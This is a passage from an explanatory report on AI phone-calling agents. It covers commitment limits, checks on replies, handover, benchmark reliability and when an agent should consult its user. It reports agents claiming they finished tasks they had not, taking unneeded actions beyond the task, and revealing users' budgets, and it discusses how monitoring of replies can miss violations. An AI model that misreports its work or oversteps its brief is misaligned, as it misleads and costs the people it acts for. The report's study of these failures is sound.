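Even a card limit that nobody can alter blocks only the payment, not the agent's agreement to the work. The garage will usually charge after it has fitted the brakes, so the card would be declined after the work was done, while the garage still had the car.

The larger weakness of withholding tools is that the agent can still make promises. If it tells a garage "She'll pay the $365 when she picks up the car," the garage can order the parts on that basis, even though the call involved no card number, login or transaction. Many phone errands work this way, because people pay for haircuts, repairs and restaurant meals at the end. A ban on payments therefore stops the agent from spending money during the call, but not from agreeing that the user will pay later.

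DialMCP has the same gap, although it enforces an unusual number of rules. It lets AI assistants place calls from the user's own number, and its maker, Gamut (2026), says that the safeguards run on its servers and that users cannot switch them off. An assistant can place one call at a time, up to three an hour and ten a day, with at most two a day to the same number. Calls can start only between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m. in the called party's local time. The servers block calls to emergency services, premium-rate lines, number ranges associated with fraud, and anyone who has asked not to receive calls. According to its documentation, DialMCP also screens the purpose of each call and ends every call within ten minutes.

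A computer can enforce most of these rules exactly, because it can count calls and check the time. None of the published rules limits what the agent may agree to. Instead, after the call, the service returns a list of the commitments made, along with the transcript and recording. Screening the purpose would not help in the garage call either, because "Book a brake repair" is a legitimate reason to phone a garage and the $45 fee comes up only later.

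### Checking each reply before it is spoken

If a calling agent writes its replies as text before speaking them, a separate program can read each reply before it reaches the speech synthesizer. The program can let the reply through, block it, or replace it with something harmless, such as "Let me check that." This catches some cases where the model ignores its instructions.

The program needs to keep a running total, because a rule that only blocks any single price above $350 would allow the $320 quote and then the $45 fee, which together come to $365. It also needs to read the receptionist's side of the conversation, because the agent accepts the fee by saying "no problem," which doesn't mention a price.

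A computer can compare two numbers almost instantly, but working out whether "no problem" is an acceptance probably requires a second language model, which could easily take a few hundred milliseconds. An agent that normally answers after 400 milliseconds would have about 300 left for the check before the pause started to suggest a refusal. To save time, a program could run the slow check only after the called party has mentioned a price or condition, or asked for consent. The agent can cover the wait by saying "one moment", and people expect a customer to think before agreeing to a price.

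The check is harder when an agent speaks each sentence as soon as the model generates it. If the full reply is "Yes, that works. But only if the total stays under $350," the agent may say the first sentence before the model has generated the second. The checking program can hold back every "yes" until the reply is complete, which is safer but slower.

The checking program can also block harmless replies. If it blocks 2 percent of them, a call with ten harmless replies has an 18 percent chance of at least one needless interruption. A stricter program would miss fewer real violations but interrupt more calls.

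The model and the check often do not fail independently, so multiplying their failure rates can understate the risk. If the model tries to exceed its limit on 3 percent of calls and the check misses one attempt in ten, only 0.3 percent of calls end with a broken limit, provided the failures are independent. But if the speech recognizer turns the $45 fee into $25, the agent and the checking program will both arrive at $345 and approve it.

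In another design, the agent must submit the total to a program for approval before it accepts anything. The program holds the user's limit and returns only yes or no. The voice agent never receives the $350 limit, so it can't reveal it to a receptionist who asks for the user's budget. That would remove one of the failures that Zhu and colleagues observed. The agent could still say "okay" without submitting the total, so the service would need to check its replies as well.

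### Making the agreement provisional

The agent might make its agreement with the garage provisional by saying, "With the fee, I need her approval before you book it. Could you keep Tuesday at nine free until noon? If you don't hear from us by then, please let it go." The user gets a message with the $365 price, the appointment time and the deadline, and decides whether to accept.

The garage cannot see the agent's instructions, whether it has a card number, or any checks on its replies. If the agent agrees only provisionally, the receptionist learns of the limit and knows not to order parts yet. The user may also catch the agent's other errors, such as a misheard fee, before anyone relies on them.

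The wording has to include a deadline for calling back and a default if nobody does. Otherwise, the garage may take silence as a yes, or keep a slot empty all morning for a customer who has lost interest. The agent should also repeat the condition at the end of the call, because closing with "Great, see you Tuesday" can undo it, particularly if the receptionist has been writing in the appointment book.

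If the agent has already accepted $320 when it hears about the fee, it has to correct itself immediately. It would do better to ask first whether the quote includes tax and all fees, and to wait for the total before accepting.

Some businesses will refuse to hold a slot. A popular restaurant on a Friday evening has little reason to hold a table that it can give to the next caller, though a garage with a quiet week loses little by keeping a slot free until noon. Provisional agreements also make more work for the business, which has to note the condition and take a second call. If an assistant asks four garages to hold Tuesday at nine and then chooses one, the other three have kept the time free for nothing. Businesses that see this often would have good reason to stop holding slots for AI callers. The assistant can reduce the burden by comparing quotes first and asking only its preferred garage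 for a hold.

The second call can also fail. DialMCP allows two calls a day to one number, so the agent would use the first to get the offer and the second to confirm it. If nobody answers the second call, the agent may have to wait until the next day, after the hold has lapsed. The user can still phone the garage herself.

Not every agreement needs to be provisional. If a table costs nothing to cancel, the agent may as well book it. Provisional agreement is more useful when the price exceeds the limit, the called party introduces a new condition, or a mistake would be expensive to reverse.

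### Can a limit get the user a better price?

A limit on what the agent may agree to protects the user from her own agent. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in "An Essay on Bargaining" (1956) that a limit can also be an advantage against the other side, because a negotiator who cannot concede may force the opponent to do so. In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who can verify the bet and has no better offer should accept $16,000.

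Schelling observed that an agent can serve the same purpose if its instructions are hard to change and the other side can see that they are. The user in the garage call seems to have such an agent. Suppose she would pay up to $400 and the garage would do the work for anything above $300. The agent says it cannot go above $350. If the garage believes this, it can choose only between $350 and no job, so it should take the $350.

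The argument weakens when the agent can reach its user in seconds. The receptionist can simply reply, "Then ask her."

Whether the garage should hold out for a higher price depends on how quickly the agent can reach the user. At $350 the garage gains $50 over its minimum, and at $365 it gains $65. Suppose the agent can't reach the user until the evening, and she will take the car elsewhere if she dislikes the price. Holding out for $365 is then worthwhile only if the chance that she agrees is better than 50 in 65, or about 77 percent, so a cautious garage might well settle for $350. If she instead answers within half a minute while the receptionist waits, the garage can still offer $350 on the same call after she refuses $365. It loses only the wait by holding out, so it has no reason to concede before she answers.

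A user who can be reached quickly therefore loses most of Schelling's advantage. She keeps a smaller one because she can decide without the receptionist on the line. She can read a message, consider whether $365 is reasonable and check another garage's price. People also often find it easier to refuse through someone else.

She could try to restore the full advantage by telling the service not to let her raise the limit during the call. But if the garage then refused to lower its price, she would lose a repair at $365 that she would have been happy to pay for. The garage would also have to believe that the limit was fixed, and any caller can claim to have no authority to raise an offer. The agent would be lying if it said it could not reach her when it could.

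A rule that a company applies to all its users is easier to believe than a limit set for one call. If restaurants learn from experience that Google's agent never gives a card number, they may stop asking it for one and send the user a payment link. But Call for Me lets the user take over at any point, as Oberoi reports, so a restaurant that insists on a deposit can still ask to speak to the user.

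Proving the agent's limit to the garage would also reveal how much the garage could charge. A signed credential of the kind South and colleagues propose could show that the agent may not exceed $350, but a garage about to quote $320 would then know it could ask for $30 more. Something close to this happened to the buyers who disclosed their budgets in the price experiment. Schelling's buyer avoids the problem by committing to the price he wants and keeping his true maximum to himself.

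For most errands, the agent is better off not giving a figure. It can truthfully say "I have to check any extra fees with her," which doesn't reveal what she would pay. The agent should say this about every extra fee, even those within the limit. If it asks for approval only when the total passes $350, a receptionist who deals with it more than once could work out roughly what the limit is.

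## How reliably do voice agents follow their instructions on a live call?

Many of the controls described so far depend on the agent following its instructions during a live call. In the garage call, it has to hear the $45 fee, add it to the $320, remember that the user wants to approve extras, and say so before the receptionist writes down the booking. In most tests of such skills, the AI instead answers the phone for an airline or a shop, and another program plays the customer. A calling agent needs many of the same skills, but the scores don't measure how often it would succeed at real errands.

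### The same task by text and by voice

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between text and voice. The researchers work at Princeton University and at Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents, though they tested other companies' models. The test uses 278 customer-service tasks from an existing text test, covering retail, airlines and telecoms. In one, a customer wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address. A language model writes the customer's lines, a speech synthesizer voices them, and the agent looks up and changes records with software tools. A program then compares the records with those a correct solution would have left, so an agent that sounds helpful but changes the wrong order fails.

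OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 85 percent of the tasks when working by text. By voice, with a clear American speaker and no background noise, xAI's model completed 51 percent, OpenAI's 49 and Google's 31. With varied accents, noise and interruptions, the scores fell to 38, 35 and 26 percent.

Sound explains only part of this gap. GPT-5 can reason at length before it replies, which the voice models could not do. GPT-4.1, a text model without that ability, completed 54 percent of tasks, barely more than the best voice model on a clean line. According to Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, the company's own account of the results, the best voice score rose from 30 percent in August 2025 to 67 percent in April 2026, when a reasoning model, xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, took the lead.

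Later models have done better still. The table gives figures as of 26 November 2026 from the *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* published by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The simulated calls come from τ-Voice 2.0, a revised version of Sierra's test. In the other test, paid participants talk to the agent live.

| Model | Simulated customers | Live participants | Delay before first sound |
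|---|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1.1 (High) | 82.8% | 92.9% | 0.80 s |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium) | 74.5% | 87.4% | 1.34 s |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6% | 94.8% | 0.81 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (High) | 68.6% | 89.1% | 1.35 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 High | 45.7% | 91.5% | 1.21 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 30.1% | 93.2% | 1.18 s |

GPT-Live-1 ran with extra instructions and a slightly different simulated caller, so its score on the simulated calls is not strictly comparable with the others.

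The tasks with live participants are closer to consumer errands. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) describes 15 tasks that require the agent to take an action, such as ordering takeout. An attempt succeeds if the agent's final entries are correct, and conversations where the participant strayed from the instructions do not count. The sample dental bookings in Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Overview* last two to just over three minutes.

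Gemini 3.8 Live succeeded in 93 percent of these short tasks but only 30 percent of the simulated customer-service calls. The newest models can evidently manage a simple booking most of the time, but some still fail on longer calls with company rules and several changes. Booking a garage appointment at the quoted price resembles the short tasks, but if the receptionist adds a fee and offers another day, the call becomes more like the customer-service calls.

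In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* gave Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 a success rate of 94.7 percent with live participants, which means it failed about one errand in 20. The 95 percent confidence interval was 91.5 to 96.8 percent, so small differences between models mean little.

The choice of tasks can matter as much as the choice of model. Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 scored 81 percent with live participants and 67 percent in Sierra's test, but 49 percent in a third test, *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026). *DuplexWorld*, by researchers at the University of Maryland and the AI services company Centific, tested five commercial systems in 3,825 simulated conversations. One of them, GPT-Realtime-2.1, completed 20 percent of its banking tasks and 67 percent of its travel tasks.

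### Following the rules every time

An agent can complete an errand and still break its instructions, for example by booking the brake repair for Tuesday but also agreeing to pay for a new hose that the user did not approve. In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) at ServiceNow, a business software company, scored task completion and instruction-following separately. They tested 12 systems on 213 simulated calls about flights, staff matters in healthcare and IT support, with five attempts at each call.

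OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 left the correct records in 74 percent of attempts. It passed only 47 percent when it also had to keep to its instructions and the facts and pronounce names and numbers correctly. An agent could fail this stricter test by misstating a fee or going ahead without a required confirmation. A language model judged whether the agent had kept to its instructions, and it agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with each other.

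The results also varied from one attempt to the next. The system with the highest accuracy, a chain built around GPT-5.4, passed 50 percent of attempts. It passed at least once in 81 percent of the scenarios, but its estimated chance of passing all five attempts at a scenario was only 22 percent. That chance would have been about 3 percent (0.504⁵) if every scenario had been equally hard for it, and 50 percent if the scenario alone had decided the result. So the system handled some scenarios more reliably than others, but luck still played a large part. If an agent booked a haircut successfully last month, its user has some reason to trust it with another haircut, but less with a disputed bill.

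Bhosale and colleagues also found that four of their five systems took more actions than the task needed in 50 to 83 percent of the customer-service conversations. The excess was largest in travel, where the right response was most often to do nothing. Unneeded actions matter for a user who wants her agent to agree to as little as possible.

### Errors peculiar to speech

People murmur "mm-hmm" to show that they are listening. An agent can mistake this for an interruption and stop mid-sentence, or it can mistake it for a yes. Suppose the agent asks a garage's receptionist, "And that includes the disposal fee?" while she is typing, and she says "mm-hmm" without really listening. The agent may conclude that the garage has confirmed the price.

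Ray and colleagues measured how often agents correctly ignored such murmurs, along with coughs and remarks meant for someone else. Google's and xAI's models did so a little more than half the time, and OpenAI's only 6 percent of the time. In one sample conversation, a customer tells someone nearby, "Give me a moment," and the agent breaks off to answer, "Sure, take your time," which delays the call by a few seconds. The test did not measure how often an agent mistakes a murmur for consent, which could cost the user money.

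Agents also answer too early. In the same conversation, a customer says "Hi, I have two prob" before the agent interrupts with "Hello!" The xAI model interrupted about 84 percent of the customer's turns, compared with 21 percent or less for the other two. On the garage call, the receptionist might say "That's $320," look at her screen, and add "plus $45 for disposal." If the agent says "Great" during the pause, it has accepted a price before hearing the total.

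People often correct themselves mid-sentence, as in "Tuesday, no, sorry, Wednesday." *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on hesitant speech of this kind. The best system completed 60 percent of the tasks, and handling self-corrections was among the problems that persisted across all systems.

Voice agents also sometimes fail to respond at all. In τ-Voice, Google's model did not answer nearly a third of the customer's turns. Bogavelli and colleagues found that many systems built as a chain of separate programs often missed short utterances and spelled-out words. A receptionist who asks "Name?" and hears nothing may hang up.

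Turn-taking has improved since those tests. Artificial Analysis runs part of an earlier version of Full-Duplex-Bench, and the newer models in the table with results on it scored between 91 and 97 percent. But they all took at least 0.8 seconds to make their first sound in Artificial Analysis's speed test, and a pause starts to suggest a refusal at 0.7 seconds. StepAudio 3 Realtime had the best turn-taking score, 98.9 percent, but took almost nine seconds to make its first sound.

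An agent can also hear every word and still misunderstand. A hostess who says "OK for 4" could mean four people or four o'clock. Ray and colleagues had two people identify the first critical error in each of 91 failed conversations. That error was in the agent's reasoning in 29 conversations and in its hearing in 26, so better speech recognition alone would still leave many failures.

Voice agents have particular trouble getting names and codes right. In τ-Voice, agents got names and email addresses wrong even after the customer spelled them letter by letter, and then could not continue because they could not verify the caller's identity. Bhosale and colleagues report an average error rate of 17 percent on details such as account numbers spoken over a simulated phone line, and 10 percent for the best system. These are rates of wrong words, and a single wrong digit makes a long number useless.

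Agents can also misspeak, and Bogavelli and colleagues found that they mostly did so on strings of letters and digits. An agent calling a garage may know the user's number plate but still say one character wrong, and the garage has no way to notice.

Test results differ on how much accents affect speech-to-speech models, which take in sound and produce the spoken reply themselves. When Bogavelli and colleagues gave their simulated callers a French accent, none of the three speech-to-speech models lost a significant amount of accuracy. Task completion by the chained systems fell by an average of 10 percentage points, and by 19 with background noise added. But in the retail part of τ-Voice, where all three models work directly on sound, accents lowered the score of xAI's model by 18 points, OpenAI's by 11 and Google's by only one.

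Part of the explanation may be that τ-Voice changes the caller's personality along with the accent, as Bogavelli and colleagues point out. It also uses several accents instead of one. Both tests use synthetic voices, and *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) reports that real accents, emotion and noise expose recognition errors that tests with clean speech miss. A consumer service phones whichever restaurant the user chooses, so it can't control which accents it encounters, and it would be unwise to assume that any model copes with all of them.

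### Five details, and reading them back

Suppose a booking depends on five details: the day, the time, the work, the price and the name. If the agent and the garage get each one right 98 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, all five are right in about 90 percent of calls (0.98⁵). That falls to 77 percent of calls if each detail is right 95 percent of the time, and to 59 percent if each is right 90 percent of the time. No test described here measures this rate for consumer bookings, so 98 percent is an assumption. It may be reasonable for a weekday but too high for an unusual surname.

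The errors are unlikely to be independent, because a bad line or an unfamiliar accent affects the whole call. Suppose that nine calls in ten have a good line and no errors, while on the tenth each detail has only an 80 percent chance of being right. The average is still 98 percent per detail, and the share of calls with no errors rises slightly, to 93 percent. But about two-thirds of the calls on a bad line contain an error. If the user's regular garage takes calls in a noisy workshop, nearly all of her calls there may be this error-prone.

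One mistake can also cause another. An agent that mistakes "four" for the time may then assume that the hostess already knows the party size and never mention it. But a conflict between details can reveal a mistake. If the garage offers "Tuesday the 14th" and the 14th is a Wednesday, the agent has a reason to ask which is right.

The obvious safeguard is to read the details back. Before it agrees, the agent can say, "So that's Tuesday at nine, new brakes, $320 with tax and all fees, for Anna Weber?" This takes six or seven seconds at the conversational speed of 175 words a minute given earlier, and adds about eight seconds to the call once the receptionist's answer and the pauses are included.

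The share of errors that reading details back catches is uncertain. If it catches four in five, each detail ends up right 99.6 percent of the time, and all five are right in 98 percent of calls. Over 100 calls, the agent would spend about 13 extra minutes and prevent seven or eight faulty bookings, or less than two minutes for each. A wrong booking takes at least one more call to fix and sometimes causes a wasted trip to the garage, so reading back seems well worth the time under these assumptions.

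The wording of a readback affects which errors it can catch. "Four, great" confirms nothing, because it is as ambiguous as what the hostess said. "A table for four people at six o'clock" gives her something to correct. "Fifteen" and "fifty" sound alike whether the agent is speaking or listening, so the agent should add "one five" after "fifteen". It should also ask the receptionist to repeat the user's name and phone number, because the agent already knows them but the garage may write them down wrongly.

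Reading details back won't catch every error. A busy receptionist may say "yep" without listening, and an agent that misheard a name may mishear the correction too. The agent also has to avoid sounding as if it is accepting the offer. If it reads back "$365 on Tuesday" and the receptionist says "Perfect, see you then," she may reasonably think they have a deal. When the price still needs the user's approval, the agent should say so in the same sentence as the price.

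### When the other person pushes

The tests above mostly involve a caller who wants the agent to succeed. But a salesperson may repeat an offer after the agent refuses it, or say that it expires in five minutes. A dishonest one may claim, "She already approved this when she dropped off the car." The agent usually cannot check such a claim during the call.

*μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. It places an agent in a conversation with several simulated people who have different wishes and authority. In one example, a family is driving to the airport and a child asks for a detour to a park. The agent may arrange the detour only if a parent agrees and the family will still arrive on time. The simulated people respond to the agent and can object when it refuses. The agent succeeds only if it handles every request correctly, including those it should refuse,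 and keeps private information private.

The best of 13 systems succeeded in 62 percent of the cases that needed only conversation and 65 percent of those that also required actions in software. The capable systems did consistently worse in larger groups. Eight openly available models all stayed below 20 percent. When Lin and colleagues separated overlapping speech and identified the speakers for the best of these eight, it still failed in 69 percent of sessions.

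These results show that agents have trouble keeping track of who may decide what. They don't measure how often an agent gives in to pressure, because a session can also fail when the agent misses a request or confuses one speaker with another. A group sharing one voice assistant also differs from a phone call with a single stranger who wants the user's money. In the written negotiations described earlier, buyers often revealed their budgets to sellers who simply asked, so a persistent salesperson may be able to learn a user's budget without lying.

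Without a measured rate, it is safer to assume that some agents will give in. A service can instruct its agent to treat any claim about what the user has approved as unconfirmed until she confirms it herself. It can back this up with the separate check on replies described earlier.

### What simulated callers leave out

Simulated callers are easier to deal with than people in some ways. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that theirs are more patient than real customers and have perfect memory. Their simulated caller also reads a transcript of what the agent says, so it can't mishear a mumbled number. All the simulated callers speak English. Sometimes the simulation fails. In 14 of the 91 failures that Ray and colleagues examined, the simulated customer made the first critical error. Bogavelli and colleagues reran 12 percent of the trials in a sample of four systems because the simulation had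 failed.

The reversed roles matter more. In these tests, the agent has the company's records and makes the booking itself, so a program can check whether the entry is correct. A calling agent has only the user's brief, and the receptionist makes the entry. She may write down Thursday even though the agent said Tuesday clearly. She may also be serving another customer, put the agent on hold, or hang up when she hears a synthetic voice.

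Live participants remove some of these differences, but Artificial Analysis selects and pays them, gives them instructions, and has them make requests of the AI. Some of the conversations sounded as if the agent had completed the request when it had not, which is a warning for users who don't listen to the call. Ray and colleagues saw the same thing in a simulated call, where the agent said it had updated a shipping address but had not changed the record.

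None of these tests covers real calls that an agent places to businesses for consumers. Barres, one of the τ-Voice researchers, says a data set that Sierra released in April 2026 contains 4,270 utterances from real customer calls, but it tests only transcription. Google's figures on how often people had to step in on Duplex calls cover real errands, but they are the company's own and describe a much older system.

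Independent researchers could study consumer calls without a simulator. They could ask volunteers to use Muse or Call for Me for ordinary errands, then contact each business the next day and compare its appointment book with the user's brief and the agent's report.

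## When should the agent bring the user into the call, and how?

When the garage's disposal fee brings the bill to $365, the agent isn't allowed to accept, and it doesn't know whether the user would pay the extra $15. It can ask her and stay on the line while she decides. She can also take over and speak to the garage herself. On some services, an operator who works for the company can take over instead.

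A human operator can clear up confusion about a date or reassure a receptionist who dislikes talking to a machine, but knows no more than the agent about what the user would pay. The user can decide that, but she may be in a meeting and unable to talk. A written question lets her answer without speaking. It also suits people who delegated the call because phone calls are hard for them. A deaf user, for example, can tap "accept" on a screen but may not be able to take over a voice call.

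| Form | Who talks to the garage | What it can settle | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question to the user | The agent | A decision or a missing fact | A user who can read and answer a message |
| Takeover by the user | The user | A decision, or a conversation the agent cannot manage | A user who is free to talk and knows what has happened so far |
| Takeover by an operator | A company employee or contractor | A misunderstanding, or a refusal to deal with a machine | Staff on duty, and a user willing to share the errand with them |

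### Asking while the garage waits

Specific triggers for consulting the user are easier to build and test than a general instruction to ask when in doubt. The agent can ask the user when the total exceeds the limit, when the business proposes work outside the brief, or when the business asks for a fact the user hasn't supplied. The agent doesn't always need to consult the user about a missing fact. The New York Times' *Google's Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019) describes a test booking in which a restaurant manager asked Duplex whether the party included children. Duplex replied that it was booking for a client and wasn't sure, and the manager was happy with that answer.

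Next, the agent has to explain the delay to the garage. It might say, "With the fee that comes to $365, so I have to check with her. Could you hold for up to 30 seconds?" The receptionist then knows that nobody has accepted the price yet, why the line will go quiet, and how long the wait could last.

The agent can use some of the time it spends waiting for the user's answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies agents that can carry on with other work during such waits. On the garage call, the agent could ask how late the garage is open or whether the user can wait there during the repair. It should wait for her answer before doing anything that sounds like completing the booking, such as spelling her name.

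A receptionist may be waiting on the line, so the agent's message has to reach the user within seconds. It should make her phone ring or vibrate, because she might not see an ordinary text for an hour. Before dialing, the agent can ask whether she will be reachable for the next half hour. If she won't be, it can skip asking her questions during the call.

The message could read: "The garage wants $365 in total, $15 over your limit, because of a $45 disposal fee. Tuesday at nine. Accept, decline or talk to them?" At the silent reading speed given earlier, those 25 words take about six seconds to read, which leaves her 24 seconds to pick up the phone and decide. Below the summary, the screen should show the speech recognizer's transcript of what the receptionist said, in case the agent has misinterpreted it.

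The 30 seconds are a guess, since there seems to be no research on how long a receptionist will wait for an AI caller to consult someone. The agent needs a default for when the time runs out. It can decline, or make a provisional agreement that lapses unless the user confirms, but the agent should never treat her silence as consent. The "accept" button has to stop working when the time is up. Otherwise she might tap it after 40 seconds and believe she has a booking that the agent has just turned down.

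### Taking over the conversation

Google's Call for Me lets the user step in without waiting for the agent to ask her a question. The Gemini app shows a live transcript of the call, and she can take over at any point, according to Engadget's *Pixel 11's Call For Me feature begins preliminary rollout*. TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* (2026) says the calling feature Google revealed the year before had neither the transcript nor the option to take over.

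Google's Hold for Me, an older feature that Call for Me also uses when a business puts it on hold, has the simplest handover. With Hold for Me alone, the user places the call herself and has the phone wait on hold. When a representative comes on the line, they hear a brief announcement that the phone is recording the call and connecting it to the user. Her phone vibrates, plays a sound and shows a notification, and the recording stops when she returns, according to Google's help site. The feature works in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and Japan, according to Google's *Learn how Hold for Me & Direct My Call keeps your data secure*.

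The handover from Hold for Me is easy because the software has not discussed the errand with anybody, so the user has nothing to catch up on and no commitment to correct. Having software wait on hold can still save the user most of the time. In the Volvo call described earlier, Muse waited on the line for 15 minutes. If the conversation afterwards took two minutes, waiting would account for 15 of the 17 minutes. Someone who hates queues but doesn't mind talking gets most of the benefit of delegating the call and keeps full control of what she says.

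Taking over halfway through a conversation is harder. A live transcript shows the agent's words only after the agent has spoken them, so the user can correct a commitment but can't prevent it. She also has to be quick. In the Cafe Prague call, a user watching the transcript would have had about 18 seconds to correct the booking before the call ended. A correction during the call is still very useful. If the user says "Sorry, I haven't agreed to that fee" before the garage hangs up, the garage probably won't have ordered any parts yet.

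A user who reads the transcript throughout spends as much time as she would making the call herself. Most people will probably look only when the phone alerts them, after they have missed the beginning. If a user joins after three minutes of continuous talk at 175 words a minute, the transcript is 525 words long and takes just over two minutes to read. She needs a summary instead, but the agent writes it and may have misunderstood the conversation.

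Research on other automated systems also describes the difficulty of taking over partway through. In her influential paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge noted that operators in industrial control rooms might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, found that drivers in a simulator took longer to resume control when they had been busy with another task. Taking over a phone call is easier than taking over a car because the user can ask the other person to repeat something, but a receptionist who has already explained the fee to the agent may not want to explain it again.

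In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. Their argument is conceptual, not experimental, but it applies well to live calls. A user can use the button to take control only if they know that something is wrong, can talk at that moment and understand what the agent has already said.

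A short routine at the handover would help. The agent says, "I'm putting her on now," and stops talking. The user gives her name and confirms the open point by asking, "You said $365 with the disposal fee, is that right?" The receptionist then knows that someone new is speaking, and any mistake in the summary is likely to come out before the user decides.

### When the company's operators take over

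Google designed Duplex to work with human operators from the start. Leviathan and Matias explained in 2018 that when the system recognized it could not complete a task alone, such as scheduling an unusually complex appointment, it signaled an operator, who could finish the task. Operators also supervised Duplex when Google introduced it to a new kind of call. They monitored its calls live and could influence its behavior until it performed well enough to call without them.

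In 2019 Google told The New York Times that humans placed about 25 percent of Duplex calls and intervened in about 15 percent of the calls that the machine started. Out of 100 calls, people placed 25 and intervened in about 11 of the other 75, so Duplex handled roughly 64 alone.

The newspaper's own tests relied more on people, with human callers making three of the four bookings it got from more than a dozen attempts with Duplex. If each booking had a 25 percent chance of a human caller, three or more out of four would happen only about one time in 20. But two of the three were at the same Tibetan restaurant, so they were hardly independent, and four bookings are too few to contradict Google's figure.

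Google said it used people partly out of consideration for businesses. It might choose a human caller when it wasn't sure a restaurant took reservations, or when the user might be a spammer. According to Android Authority's *Google Duplex callers are sometimes actually humans (Updated)* (2019), the system checked whether the name on the reservation looked like a prank, the phone number was from outside the United States, or the restaurant was in a hotel. The checks could be crude. Google suggested it had used a human caller for the Tibetan restaurant because it lacked signs that the restaurant took reservations, but it used one again the next day, after the first booking had succeeded.

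Assigning the call to a human before dialing has an advantage over handing it to one midway, because the restaurant deals with one caller throughout and nobody has to catch up. But deciding in advance doesn't help with problems that appear only during the conversation, such as the garage's extra fee.

These rates are dated, because they describe a 2019 system that booked restaurant tables and had no large language model. The nearest recent figures come from Meta, which began a test in September 2026 in which contractors placed some of the calls for its AI agent, Muse. According to The Business Times' *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, a Meta vice-president wrote in an internal post that some tests with human callers had reached success rates of 95 to 98 percent, compared with a "lower percentage" for AI. These figures measure how often calls succeeded,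 not how often people intervened, and the article doesn't explain what counted as success. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, found it unclear how often Muse passed calls to people. There seems to be no public intervention rate for 2026 services to compare with Google's 15 percent.

Meta turned to contractors because businesses were rejecting the AI. According to Financial Express' *Why are Meta employees concerned about Muse’s phone calls?*, one employee reported that his insurance company kept hanging up when it heard that Muse was an AI. A human caller can get past this kind of refusal, but the agent can't get past it by asking the user a question.

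The test also showed the risks a human caller can pose to the user. CNA's *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent Muse* reports that Meta enabled the human concierge for half of its employees, who could opt out by joining a group. One tester learned only after a call that a person had made it, and was concerned about information shared on the assumption that only software would handle it. Another employee had asked Muse to negotiate his cable bill and found in the transcript that the contractor had made a racist reference. Meta withdrew the feature, at least temporarily, and the vice-president admitted that starting without proper disclosure had been a mistake.

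Meta told employees that the contractors had received a lot of training in keeping data safe. One employee fairly objected that training is not a security mechanism. The service could instead show an operator only the facts the user approved for the call. It could also ask the user beforehand whether an operator may handle the call, as the same employee suggested. An operator who hears the $365 total should ask the user the same question the agent would have asked.

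### What a question is worth

Interruptions burden the user, so the agent needs a way to decide when a question is worth asking. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is an 80 percent chance she would accept $365. If the agent declines when she would have said yes, she loses the equivalent of $40 in time and trouble finding another garage. An interruption is equivalent to losing $5, and there is a 30 percent chance that she doesn't answer in time, in which case the agent declines.

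Declining immediately costs her $32 on average (0.8 × $40). Asking costs $5 for the interruption. If she answers, she makes the right choice for herself and loses nothing more. There is a 30 percent chance that she doesn't answer, which leads to the same $32 average loss, so asking costs $14.60 on average ($5 + 0.3 × $32).

The general rule needs four quantities: *p*, the chance that she would accept; *L*, the loss from wrongly declining; *c*, the cost of interrupting her; and *q*, the chance of no answer. Declining costs *pL* and asking costs *c + qpL*, so asking is better when

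*p > c / ((1 − q)L)*

With the figures above, the right side is 5 / (0.7 × 40), or about 18 percent, so the agent doesn't need an accurate estimate of what the user would say. If it put the chance at 80 percent when the truth was 40, asking would still be right. At 80 percent, asking remains better unless she misses more than 84 percent of such messages or an interruption costs her more than $22.40.

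The comparison has only two options because a hard limit forbids the agent from accepting $365 without asking. Without the limit, the agent could also say yes. If a wrong yes costs the user only the extra $15, accepting costs her $3 on average, compared with $14.60 for asking. Asking becomes better than accepting once a wrong yes would cost her more than about $36, assuming the agent accepts if she doesn't answer. The hard limit therefore makes the agent ask in some cases where a sensible human assistant would just agree. This is a drawback for small sums, and a user can reduce it by setting the limit a little higher.

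Several recent papers apply this kind of calculation to language models. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an agent weighs the expected gain from asking a question against the effort it demands of the user. The usual alternative is to ask whenever the agent's confidence falls below a fixed threshold, such as 80 percent, whether it is choosing between two equally convenient appointments or deciding on a $2,000 repair. In tests on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, the paper's method matched or beat the best hand-tuned thresholds. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) proposes a similar system that estimates what the user probably meant before deciding whether to ask or act.

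Both methods still require estimates. If a model wrongly estimates that the user would never pay more than $350, it will assign little value to asking her, which is another reason to make the important triggers fixed rules.

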